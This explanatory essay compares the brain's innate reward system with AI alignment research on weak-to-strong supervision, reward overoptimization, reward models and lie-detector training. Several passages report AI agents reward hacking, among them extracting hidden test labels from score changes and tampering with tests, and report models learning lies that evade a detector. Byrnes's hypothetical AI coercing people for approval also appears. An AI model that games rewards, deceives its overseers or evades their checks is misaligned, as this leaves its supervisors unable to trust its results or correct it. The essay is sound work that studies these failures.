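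Despite these doubts about alcohol, semaglutide's effect on appetite is well established, so people can already alter at least one of their innate drives. They usually do it for their health, which natural selection would generally have favoured too. But nothing in the brain's arrangement limits such changes to good ones, because the steering subsystem has no way to block a drug based on a person's reasons for taking it.

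For most of human history, people had few ways to make precise changes to their innate drives. Those drives may therefore have stayed stable more because people didn't understand the relevant chemistry and anatomy than because the brain protects the drives from change. An AI that could read and edit its own code would not face that obstacle. Hinton hopes it would want to keep its concern for people. The semaglutide results don't test that hope, because most people who take the drug for their weight would be glad to have less appetite.

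### Help from outside the brain

Other forces besides innate drives have helped keep human motives within bounds. Natural selection had many generations to remove animals whose drives steered them badly, and major changes to the brain happened slowly. A person also lives among others of roughly equal power, who can punish behaviour they won't tolerate.

One reader of the 2017 LessWrong post doubted that AI developers would have the same advantage of slowness, because engineers often discover unusual failures in systems that have worked for years or passed millions of tests. This objection has force, because testing before release can reveal some rare failures only if it lasts long enough and resembles the conditions the system will later operate in.

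In a separate exchange, commenters debated how clever evolution is. One suggested that if something as stupid as evolution had almost solved the alignment problem, people should find it much easier. When another claimed that evolution is smarter than a person, someone objected that it wastes most of its computing power because it can't look ahead or pass a solution from one species to another, so anyone working full-time on improving a bacterium could find something useful well before evolution did. The next reply cited antibiotic resistance as a reason not to underestimate evolution. Foresight helps in finding improvements, but it helps less with rare failures, because it covers only the ones someone thinks to look for.

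Selection also removes failures instead of correcting them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century and have only a few today. Their innate drives didn't stop them from forming celibate communities. The communities dwindled because they had no children of their own and attracted too few converts. This kind of selection would be no use for a single AI system powerful enough to do irreversible harm the first time it failed.

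Another commenter on the LessWrong post observed that when a person's cortex departs too far from what the older brain steers it toward, other people put that person in jail or an asylum. The psychopathy figures are consistent with this. In the samples used to set norms for the PCL-R, 15.7 per cent of male prisoners and 10.3 per cent of female prisoners reached the threshold for psychopathy. The rate in the general population is 1.2 per cent, but part of the difference arises because the checklist gives points for juvenile delinquency and broken parole.

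Punishment works because one person can rarely overpower everyone else. In another exchange under the post, one reader said that people have only roughly similar values and that the resulting world is not so dreadful. A second reader asked whether the first would therefore give one person control of every nuclear weapon. The first replied that nuclear war would then be impossible, and that the real danger was a dictator, whose rule most people could bear. If, as this reply suggests, ordinary innate drives can't be relied on to stop an unchecked person from becoming a dictator, part of what we call good steering comes from the balance of power between people. The reader's view of dictatorship also looks optimistic given the history of the twentieth century.

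Another objection in the comments was that the older brain can't tell whether the cortex is working in its interest. If even a well-meaning learner may deceive its supervisor, the supervisor can't use honesty as a sign of good intentions. Byrnes's later theory partly answers this, because the steering subsystem doesn't need to judge intentions when it can check results itself, for example by tasting salt or measuring the blood. It can't check this way whether a friend is loyal or a business plan is honest, so there the learner has to rely largely on its own judgement and other people's.

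The best defense of the brain example is that other people's help depends partly on steering, because people punish cruelty partly because their innate drives make them care about its victims. A supervisor that works in most individuals can therefore help contain the few in whom it fails. For this to work with AI, the well-behaved systems would have to outnumber the dangerous ones and be strong enough to restrain them. The systems would also have to fail independently, but those with similar training may well share the same faults.

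## Comparing the brain with experiments in which weak models supervise strong ones

Researchers can measure how much a supervisor's limits hold back an AI model by training copies of the model on different labels. A 2023 OpenAI study, in which small language models supervised much larger ones, started this line of research. Nobody can run the same comparison on the brain, because it would require raising the same child twice, once with an ordinary hypothalamus and once with an ideal one.

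### The OpenAI method

The researchers used models that had already completed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Each comparison took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This model became the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
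3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the ceiling, shows how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the student 80 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent. The PGR is 20/30, or two thirds. But the PGR doesn't show how large the gap is. If the ceiling were 62 per cent, a student at 61 per cent would have a PGR of one half while scoring only one point above the supervisor.

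The PGR could easily have been 0 in every experiment, since training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers hoped for a higher PGR because the student was a large model that had probably picked up the relevant knowledge during pretraining, in which case the labels would only have to bring out an ability it already had.

### Results for language, chess and reward modelling

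The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about 10 million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students almost always did better than their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25 per cent.

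The researchers raised that median to nearly 80 per cent by changing the training objective to also favour confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. The change helped little, and sometimes made performance worse, when the supervisor and student were close in size.

The results were more mixed for chess puzzles, in which the models had to find the best first move. With the smallest supervisors, the PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 40 per cent when the two models were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. The researchers got better results by using a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This method helped only a little with the language questions.

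In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers use such models in place of human raters during reinforcement learning, so this task is the closest of the three to real supervision. It also gave the worst results, with a PGR usually around 10 per cent and almost never above 20. Small steps didn't help. Extra pretraining on the conversations, without preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR.

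When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. It fell because the student had begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have.

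OpenAI lists two reasons why these results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and write, so they could easily learn to imitate human mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice imitating small models, and the larger ones copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, the pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, but no text contains examples of abilities that no human has.

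The researchers partly answered the second worry. They used AlexNet, an old image-recognition program, to supervise a stronger vision model that had learned from images without labels, and the stronger model did much better than AlexNet. They also measured how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, but they didn't train a chatbot to score well on those models, a step that matters a great deal in practice.

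### Why a student can be more accurate than its labels

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student's improvement is at least as large as its *misfit*, the average squared difference between its predictions and the weak labels:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose two molecules both have a true solubility of 5, and the supervisor predicts 4 for one and 8 for the other. Its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Because of its pretraining, the student represents the two molecules as alike and has to give both the same number. The number that best fits the supervisor's labels is 6. The misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those labels, is then (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error against the true values is 1, which equals the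 supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The student reproduced the average of the two labels, which was too high by 1, but it couldn't reproduce the difference between them, which was also a mistake.

The proof measures error by squared differences and assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the labels. It also assumes that the functions the student can learn form a *convex* set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only the network's last layer. The true function must also be one the student can learn, though a weaker version of the result only requires it to be close to one.

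That last assumption matters most. If the molecules' true solubilities were 4 and 8, the supervisor would be perfect and the student, still stuck at 6, would have an error of 4. The misfit would be the same as before, but it would now measure how much worse the student was than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the two models, making the one with the poorer representation the student. Disagreement between a student and its supervisor therefore doesn't show which of them is right.

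In tests on artificial data and on predicting the properties of real molecules, the improvement was almost equal to the misfit when the better model was the student. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result from predicting quantities to classification, which most of the language experiments involve.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) proves a related result without assuming that the set is convex or contains the truth.

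The theory implies that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one, which *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows in general terms. A student inherits only the errors that it can represent, so a supervisor's scattered mistakes may do little harm, while a consistent bias is passed on in full. In the first molecule example, a supervisor that predicted 7 for both molecules would have an error of 4, compared with 5 for the original supervisor. But its student would learn to predict 7 and keep the whole error, while the original supervisor's student has an error of only 1.

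### The strongest results since 2023

By 2026 the best methods had closed nearly the whole gap on some tests. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each of its labels was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. In multiple-choice tests of knowledge, a supervisor that got 52.6 per cent right produced a student that got 87.1 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent when the same student model was trained on correct answers. Across eight pairings of models, the filtered labels worked as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

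The small network needs correct labels to learn from, though they can come from a different test in the same format. Its scores became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. So the method suits only a supervisor who can check at least some of the work in a field.

These experiments also show that PGR can overstate the effect of supervision, because a large model may do much better than its supervisor before it has seen any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured improvement from the untrained student's score. The table compares the two measures for a student with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), whose supervisor scored 43.1 per cent.

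| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Gap closed, counting from the supervisor | Gap closed, counting from the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Training on plain weak labels gives a PGR of 83 per cent, but no training at all gives 81, so little of that score comes from the labels. OpenAI's figures are probably less inflated, because its researchers trained each supervisor on the task first. But they too found that their largest models could do many of the language tasks after seeing just five examples.

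Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models without a supervisor. Their method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. Models trained on these labels judged whether claims were true and whether solutions to maths problems were right as well as models trained on correct labels. The method also reached 80 per cent accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60 per cent for human annotators.

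They also designed a task that the method should fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. The method did no better than chance, because the model couldn't infer this arbitrary preference from what it knew about poetry.

AI agents have also done some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve PGR on a task that involves predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, they could submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test data, so the figure partly reflects trial and error on that test.

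Results on new tasks are a better test of the agents' methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method worked in maths but reduced performance in coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no significant improvement. They suspect that the way they extracted the model's preferences was too simple.

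Success on clean test data may also be a poor guide to performance on messier tasks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) introduces datasets with a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth. This feature misled every method studied, and combining several predictors only partly solved the problem. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies a similar problem, in which the supervisor and the data share a misleading pattern. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results.

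As of October 2026, weak labels can almost replace correct ones on some questions whose answers people already know. Results for commercial models are mixed. Anthropic's agents did not significantly improve Sonnet 4, but the method that uses no outside labels produced an assistant based on Sonnet 4 that another AI model scored about as highly, on average, as one trained with human labels.

### How the brain's arrangement differs

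Nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) for the brain, because PGR is measured against a ceiling, and we don't know what a person would want if their cortex had been perfectly supervised. The brain also differs from the experiments in what the supervisor sends, when supervision starts, how long it continues and what it has to achieve.

A weak model supervises with labels, each of which gives a supposedly correct answer, whereas a reward only grades what the learner has done. The brain may use something like labels too, since in Byrnes's theory each thought assessor learns from the command that the steering subsystem actually sends. But an assessor that predicts a racing heart only has to match that command, so it should imitate it perfectly. A student that perfectly imitates a weak model has a PGR of 0, because it performs no better than the weak model.

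The student in the AI experiments has finished pretraining before supervision begins, and this seems to be essential. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used copies of two large language models, saved at 154 points in one model's pretraining and 317 in the other's, and trained each copy on a smaller model's labels. The earliest copies scored no higher than the smaller model, later copies scored higher, and the scores then levelled off.

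The cortex, by contrast, gets rewards from birth, so the innate circuits are already acting on it as it builds up knowledge. That may make steering easier, because the learner isn't far ahead of the circuits at first, much as small steps helped in chess. A baby also knows nothing about its hypothalamus, whereas a language model's pretraining text describes human raters, their tastes and their mistakes. Every student in these experiments was pretrained before the weak supervision began, so the results can't show how much the order matters.

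Supervision in the AI experiments also works best if it stops early. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a student with good pretraining quickly outperformed its supervisor, but with much longer training it began to repeat the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study of language models in which adding more labels from the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

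The hypothalamus supervises the cortex for a lifetime, yet the cortex remains more capable. This is probably because the hypothalamus doesn't supply answers to the problems the cortex is good at solving. It rewards eating but doesn't specify how to earn the money for food, so the cortex has no wrong answer to copy.

The largest difference is that weak labels mostly bring out knowledge the student already has, while innate circuits have to make a learner want something. In the example of the poems about the sun, a language model can easily recognise the word "sun", but somebody still has to convey that poems containing it are the ones to prefer. The brain is evidence about making a learner want something, whereas high PGRs in maths or general knowledge are not, because even a model that predicts people's preferences perfectly needn't act on them.

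### What a pass-or-fail reward can do

It may not take much information to convey a preference. Suppose an AI agent spends an hour writing a program and then gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If the chance of passing is *p*, the average information in that reward is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits

A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit of information on average, however long the episode lasts. It reaches 1 bit when passing and failing are equally likely. If the agent passes only one time in a hundred, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain.

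Weak labels can carry even less information. If yes and no are equally common answers, a yes-or-no label from a supervisor that is right 60 per cent of the time carries about 0.03 bits about the correct answer. It would take more than 30 such labels to match the information in one label from a supervisor that is always right.

A reward of one bit an hour is far too little to teach anyone programming. But a pretrained model can already write programs in several ways, so the reward only has to change how often it uses each. Suppose the model works carefully in 1 episode out of 100 and hastily in the other 99, and that careful work passes 80 per cent of the time and hasty work 20 per cent. After each round, the developers retrain the model only on its successful attempts, so that it uses each method as often as it appeared in those attempts.

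Careful work passes four times as often as other work, so each round multiplies its odds by four. The odds rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 1,024 to 99 after five rounds, which means the model then works carefully 91 per cent of the time. Innate reward could influence a person in much the same way, because a lifetime of reward can select among the things the cortex has learned, even though it can't specify what the cortex knows.

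This kind of selection has two limits. If the model never works carefully, there is no success to reinforce. And the reward can't favour careful work over anything else that passes just as often. If the model occasionally tampers with the tests, and tampering always works, each round multiplies the odds of tampering relative to careful work by 1.25. That signal is strong enough to steer the model toward tampering.

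### Optimizing a fixed reward harder

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a system gets better at satisfying an imperfect reward. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Then they optimized a chatbot's answers against a small model and scored the results with the large one as well. Both scores rose at first. With more optimization, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's peaked and then fell.

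One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that scores highest. For this method, they found that the change in the large model's score roughly followed

*d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones. For large *n*, its square is about ln *n* − 1. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, true quality peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 gives only three quarters of the peak improvement, and at *d* = 4 there is no improvement left.

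The decline was slower for reinforcement learning, and larger reward models gave better results. The problem wasn't much worse for a larger chatbot than for a smaller one, which is mildly encouraging for weak supervision, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

These curves show a gradual loss of quality. More recent systems also engage in *reward hacking*, scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 did this in several ways. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also changed one prediction at a time, resubmitted the whole set, and worked out the correct label from the change in their score.

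None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. Wen and colleagues report that the agents found new ones after each fix, and that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. But the team had the correct answers and could inspect the agents' work, advantages that a weak supervisor of a much stronger system would lack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind a cyberattack that summer seemed to focus mainly on how their test's scorer worked.

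Innate rewards are less fixed than a test score. Food becomes less rewarding as a person fills up, so pursuing it without limit gains them little, whereas a scorer rewards the hundredth hack as much as the first. But people can also get around the brain's limits, as addictive drugs show.

### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the most optimistic reading of the comparison in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. One of their main arguments is that developers have better access to an AI than innate reward circuits have to the brain. Those circuits act directly on the brain's connections through simple learning rules, and this is enough to give almost everyone certain motives, such as empathy for friends. Unlike parents and employers, developers can calculate how each parameter affects the result,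 adjust all of them, and test the same system in thousands of situations without its remembering any of them.

Byrnes replied that adjusting a system is different from understanding it. Developers can change every number in a model, but they mostly can't tell what the numbers do. Precise adjustment also optimizes for whatever score the developers have chosen, so if tampering with the tests earns the highest score, training will efficiently reinforce tampering. Evolution chose the rewards for the brain's circuits, and nobody has yet worked out which innate rewards produce compassion.

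Belrose and Pope also argue that human values are easy to learn. Moral judgements appear throughout the text that models train on, and children grasp basic morality long before they have adult abilities, so an AI should understand what people value before it becomes dangerous. This is plausible, and today's language models can discuss ethics well. But understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it, as Byrnes's account of psychopathy suggests. The agents that extracted the test labels were capable of research on weak supervision, so they could probably have explained why this was cheating.

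Byrnes also asked whether people would drop the argument if developers started to train powerful AI very differently from the language models of 2023. The question is reasonable, though reward hacking is also a problem for systems built on language models.

Finally, Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. The evidence for chains like this is mixed. OpenAI's researchers found that small steps helped in chess but not in reward modelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had more success with filtered labels, and found that the gains grew when each trained student became the next supervisor. A chain can still pass on a consistent bias. In the molecule example, the student that learned to predict 6 for both molecules has removed most of its supervisor's error. But if it then supervises a stronger model that also represents the molecules as alike, that model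 will learn to predict 6 as well.

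## Deciding which features of the brain could be used to train AI

Developers could consider borrowing at least four features from the brain: several separate reward channels, a distribution of reward instead of an average, learned assessors tied to simple ground-truth signals, and reward that continues throughout life. AI researchers already use something like each of these, which gives us some evidence about how well they work outside the brain.

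### Several reward channels

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number. If two answers score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first answer is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, and an answer that leads another by 2 points has about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. A *multi-objective reward model*, the closest AI method to the brain's separate reward channels, instead gives each answer several scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns from answers that people or other AI models have rated on each quality. If padding makes an answer look more helpful, the answer should lose points for verbosity.

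*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra scores make reward hacking harder when the prompts differ from those the reward model was trained on. Small reward models picked the best of up to 405 answers to each prompt. A larger model with 7 billion parameters, which stood in for human judgement, then scored the chosen answers. In a second test, the small models supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

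Combining a single-score model with a separately trained multi-objective model helped in reinforcement learning, but it did worse than an ordinary single-score model at picking the best answer because its multi-objective half was weak. Good ratings of individual qualities are scarce and expensive. Training both kinds of score together on one shared network beat every alternative in both tests. This method also let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

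More channels don't guarantee a better supervisor. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with the same underlying network. The one that scores 19 qualities averaged 62.3 across five benchmarks, while the one that gives a single score averaged 64.3.

The channels are also less independent than those in an animal. Hunger and thirst depend on different sensors, so something that fools one may not affect the other, but all 19 scores come from one network scoring the same answer. A false statement that sounds right may score well for correctness, helpfulness and coherence, so this method doesn't address deception that the raters can't detect.

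### A distribution of reward

The optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons mostly describe the learner's own predictions, whereas distributional reward models put the distribution into the reward itself. One reason for this is that people disagree. Wang and colleagues analysed answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For 43 per cent of the answers, the helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart, and 24 per cent received both low and high ratings. An average of 2 could mean that everyone found an answer mediocre, or that half the raters loved it and half hated it.

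Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible reward for the answer, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. It does this 32 times to produce 32 possible rewards. Using just their average, it scored 66.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the model with 19 fixed scores and 64.1 for one that predicts a set of quantiles. The samples also loosely track human disagreement about helpfulness. They fell into separate groups for 63 per cent of the answers that sharply divided raters, and for 38 per cent of those on which raters roughly agreed.

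The spread was most useful when the model could skip cases. When it skipped the 30 per cent it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose by 2.8 points on average on one benchmark and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on another. When it had to judge every case, using the spread added less than half a point. The best single-score model in the comparison averaged 76.9 but had different training data, so good data may well matter more than the form of the reward.

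A distribution also lets developers train a chatbot cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that replaces an uncertain reward *r* with

cautious reward = −β × ln(average of *e*^(−*r*/β))

where β (beta) sets the degree of caution. With a very large β the result is close to the plain average, and with a very small β it is close to the lowest plausible reward. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 10 points and the other two give it 0. The average is 8, but with a β of 5 the cautious reward is only 5.9. An answer to which all ten give 7 points keeps its 7. The plain average favours the disputed answer, and the cautious rule favours the other one.

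The 2025 version of *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* proposes a similar correction, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a test of a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original behaviour. Without that penalty, a chatbot trained on the pessimistic reward had a win rate of 40.8 per cent, against 7.2 per cent for one trained on the ordinary reward. With the penalty, the ordinary reward did slightly better, at 40.2 per cent against 36.0. Pessimism therefore seems to protect against much the same problem as the penalty.

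None of this helps when the reward models all confidently make the same mistake. If all ten give a persuasive falsehood 10 points, they don't disagree, so the cautious reward is also 10. Hahami and colleagues say the rule works only if the uncertainty is accurate, and cite earlier research in which groups of reward models shared faults.

### Assessors that read the learner's own activity

In Byrnes's theory, assessors let the steering subsystem respond to what an animal is thinking as well as to what it does. His working notes, *Reward Function Design*, explain why this matters. If the innate circuits could punish only the sight of a spider, a person could end the punishment by closing his eyes, and would eventually learn that a nearby spider is fine as long as he can't see it. If an assessor responds to his belief that a spider is nearby, the punishment continues after he closes his eyes.

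Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour or the state of the world, and he thinks almost every reward function in AI research is of this kind. Under such a reward, punishing an AI for lying amounts to punishing it for getting caught, so he expects a capable AI to learn to avoid detection.

The closest AI method is to train a small detector on a model's internal activity and use its output in training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used such a detector to filter weak labels, although it read the supervisor's activity instead of the learner's. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tried something closer to Byrnes's idea in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They used a lie detector to help label answers for training, then checked whether the trained model had become honest or learned to fool the detector.

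Training produced both honest and deceptive models. When the model learned from its own answers, it could end up deceptive more than 85 per cent of the time, because it had found lies that the detector missed. A sufficiently accurate detector, or a strong enough penalty for changing its behaviour, made it honest. When the model learned from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25 per cent with detectors of realistic accuracy.

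A learner trained against a detector can therefore change in ways that make the detector useless. The brain's assessors may be less vulnerable to this because simple events keep correcting them. For example, an assessor that predicts the taste of salt is corrected whenever the tongue detects something else. A lie detector can be corrected only by someone who knows which statements are lies, so it can't be corrected on claims that no person can check.

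Byrnes doesn't think reading an AI's internal activity will be enough either. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that a brain-like AI might have millions of learned concepts and would keep changing as it ran. Developers who paused it to examine each change could lose to a competitor who didn't.

### Reward that continues throughout life

People receive innate rewards throughout their lives, but most AI models stop learning from reward before release. Marblestone noted in Asterisk that no AI at the time could learn fully continuously. The closest method in commercial use is online reinforcement learning, in which developers keep updating a model based on its users' reactions.

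Cursor, a company that makes programming software, described such a system in September 2025. Its model suggests the programmer's next edit, and each new version learns from how people respond to the last one. Cursor illustrated the method with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

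0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only if the chance is above 25 per cent. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the rate at which users accepted them was 28 per cent higher.

But users can accept code that contains a mistake, and if the reward never stops, the learner has more time to find ways to please them without helping them. Byrnes calls this problem "over-sculpting". Continued training makes an AI's motives fit its reward ever more closely, including the reward's errors. In his most extreme example, an AI whose reward includes human approval kidnaps people's families to force them to approve.

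Developers could stop the reward early, but the AI's motives would then depend on what it understood at that point. Nobody could be sure how it would extend them to ideas it learned later. Byrnes calls this "under-sculpting" and says he has no elegant way to avoid both problems. Continued reward can therefore correct motives that have gone wrong, but not a mistake in the reward itself.

### Are today's objectives too simple?

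Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment may suffer from "architectural under-specification". Evolution gave animals many opposing drives, whereas developers first build a powerful learner and then adjust it with human feedback. In one of their examples, an AI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting power-ups, because this scored more than finishing the race. A separate drive to finish might have prevented this.

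The suggestion is plausible, but the cell types of the mouse brain can't show that it holds for AI. A reward model that returns a single number can still be complex, because the network that calculates the number may have billions of parameters. People have many drives and still overeat refined food. Adding drives could also give a learner more errors to exploit if each new drive has its own flaws.

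Byrnes is more concerned with which rewards developers choose than with how many. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he imagines AlphaZero with its rewards for winning and losing swapped. The same learning procedure would then produce an expert at losing. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He says neuroscience has a similar imbalance, because researchers interested in AI study the cortex and striatum far more than the hypothalamus.

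He thinks nobody knows which reward function would make a powerful AI care about people, and he allows that none may exist. But to him, human social instincts seem to show that some reward functions can produce a learner that isn't ruthless. Because people are compassionate only some of the time, this example is still far from a specification an engineer could use.

Marblestone seems right to doubt that knowledge of how the brain's reward system steers people would carry over to a superintelligence. A reward that produces kindness in a person who depends on other people might not produce it in a system that doesn't need them.

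### What neuroscientists would have to measure

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, set out a roadmap of ways in which brain research could make AI safer. Marblestone and Zador are among its authors. One proposal is to infer the brain's reward functions and *loss functions*, the measures of error that learning reduces. The roadmap names three methods:

- **Task-driven networks.** Researchers train artificial networks on tasks that the brain may have evolved to perform, then compare the networks with real brains.
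- **Inverse reinforcement learning.** They work backward from an animal's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it.
- **Phylogenetic comparison.** They compare related species to see how differences in behaviour go with differences in the brain.

None of these would be enough alone. A squirrel that buries nuts might find burying rewarding, or it might have learned that buried nuts are useful later. Its behaviour in an ordinary autumn fits both explanations. Researchers would have to change the situation, for example by always removing the nuts it buries, and see whether the squirrel keeps burying more.

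The roadmap discusses which tasks, recordings, brain areas, animals and amounts of data each proposal would need. To study parental care, researchers might let mice choose between food and a crying pup, and record from the hypothalamus, dopamine neurons and cortex at the same time. They could repeat the experiment in a related species that gives its young less care. The reward they infer should then predict what the animals do in situations they hadn't used to infer it. Marblestone expects that testing Byrnes's theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

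Mineault and colleagues also warn against copying people wholesale, since humans wage war and favour their own groups. They recommend copying only the features that make people safe. This could be difficult if one drive produces both good and bad behaviour. Byrnes proposes that people get an innate reward from the approval of those they admire, even when they only imagine it. He thinks this drive helps people follow social norms but also leads them to seek status and to mock strangers for their clothes. An AI built with the same drive might show all of these behaviours.

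### Language models or brain-like learners

The value of this research depends partly on how developers will build the most capable AI systems. Byrnes argues that a wish for justice can't appear in a reinforcement learner without some reward to produce it. He gives the example of *MuZero*, a DeepMind reinforcement learning program that would act at random forever if its reward were always 0. A language model that has never received a reward can still write a moving plea for justice, because it has learned to predict text by people who wanted justice.

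Byrnes attributes most of language models' abilities to this kind of imitation, and thinks it also explains why they often follow instructions sensibly. He therefore doubts that we can learn much from their good behaviour about a future AI that learns mainly from reward, as he believes the brain does. For such an AI, the reward function would matter from the beginning, and knowledge of the hypothalamus could be valuable.

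With language models, developers also avoid much of the problem that assessors are supposed to solve. The genome can't name a concept that a child will learn years later, but a developer can write the word "honesty", which the model already connects to a great deal of human writing. One reader of Byrnes's proposal pointed out that developers can have another language model judge answers against written principles and turn its judgements into reward. Developers still have to make the model act on the concept when nobody can check. Separate scores and distributions of reward are already useful for this kind of training, whether or not anyone builds brain-like AI.

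The choice between the two kinds of system may not be sharp, because developers now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning too. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming especially well, since a computer can often check the answer. Byrnes says his argument about AI learning to avoid getting caught would apply equally to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement. So how much of a model's ability comes from reward probably matters more than whether we call it a language model.

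Byrnes expects brain-like AI partly because a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers objected that a new driver has already spent years learning to see and move, and that engineers have spent a century redesigning roads for human drivers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the brain's rewards, or even its learning method, explain the difference.

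### A test with learners of five sizes

Researchers could test directly whether a simple, fixed reward keeps steering learners as they become more capable. Zhang and colleagues compared the score that a chatbot was trained to raise with a more trusted score. The same comparison would work across learners of different sizes.

A learner on a simulated farm might look after young animals for a season, with the aim that they are healthy at the end. The reward comes from a short program that can't assess health and only detects animals and distress calls within ten metres. It gives the learner 1 point for each minute near a quiet animal and takes away 1 point for each minute near a crying one. Parents similarly use crying as a crude but useful sign that something is wrong. The learner could earn points by keeping the animals quiet, either by feeding and treating them or by gagging them.

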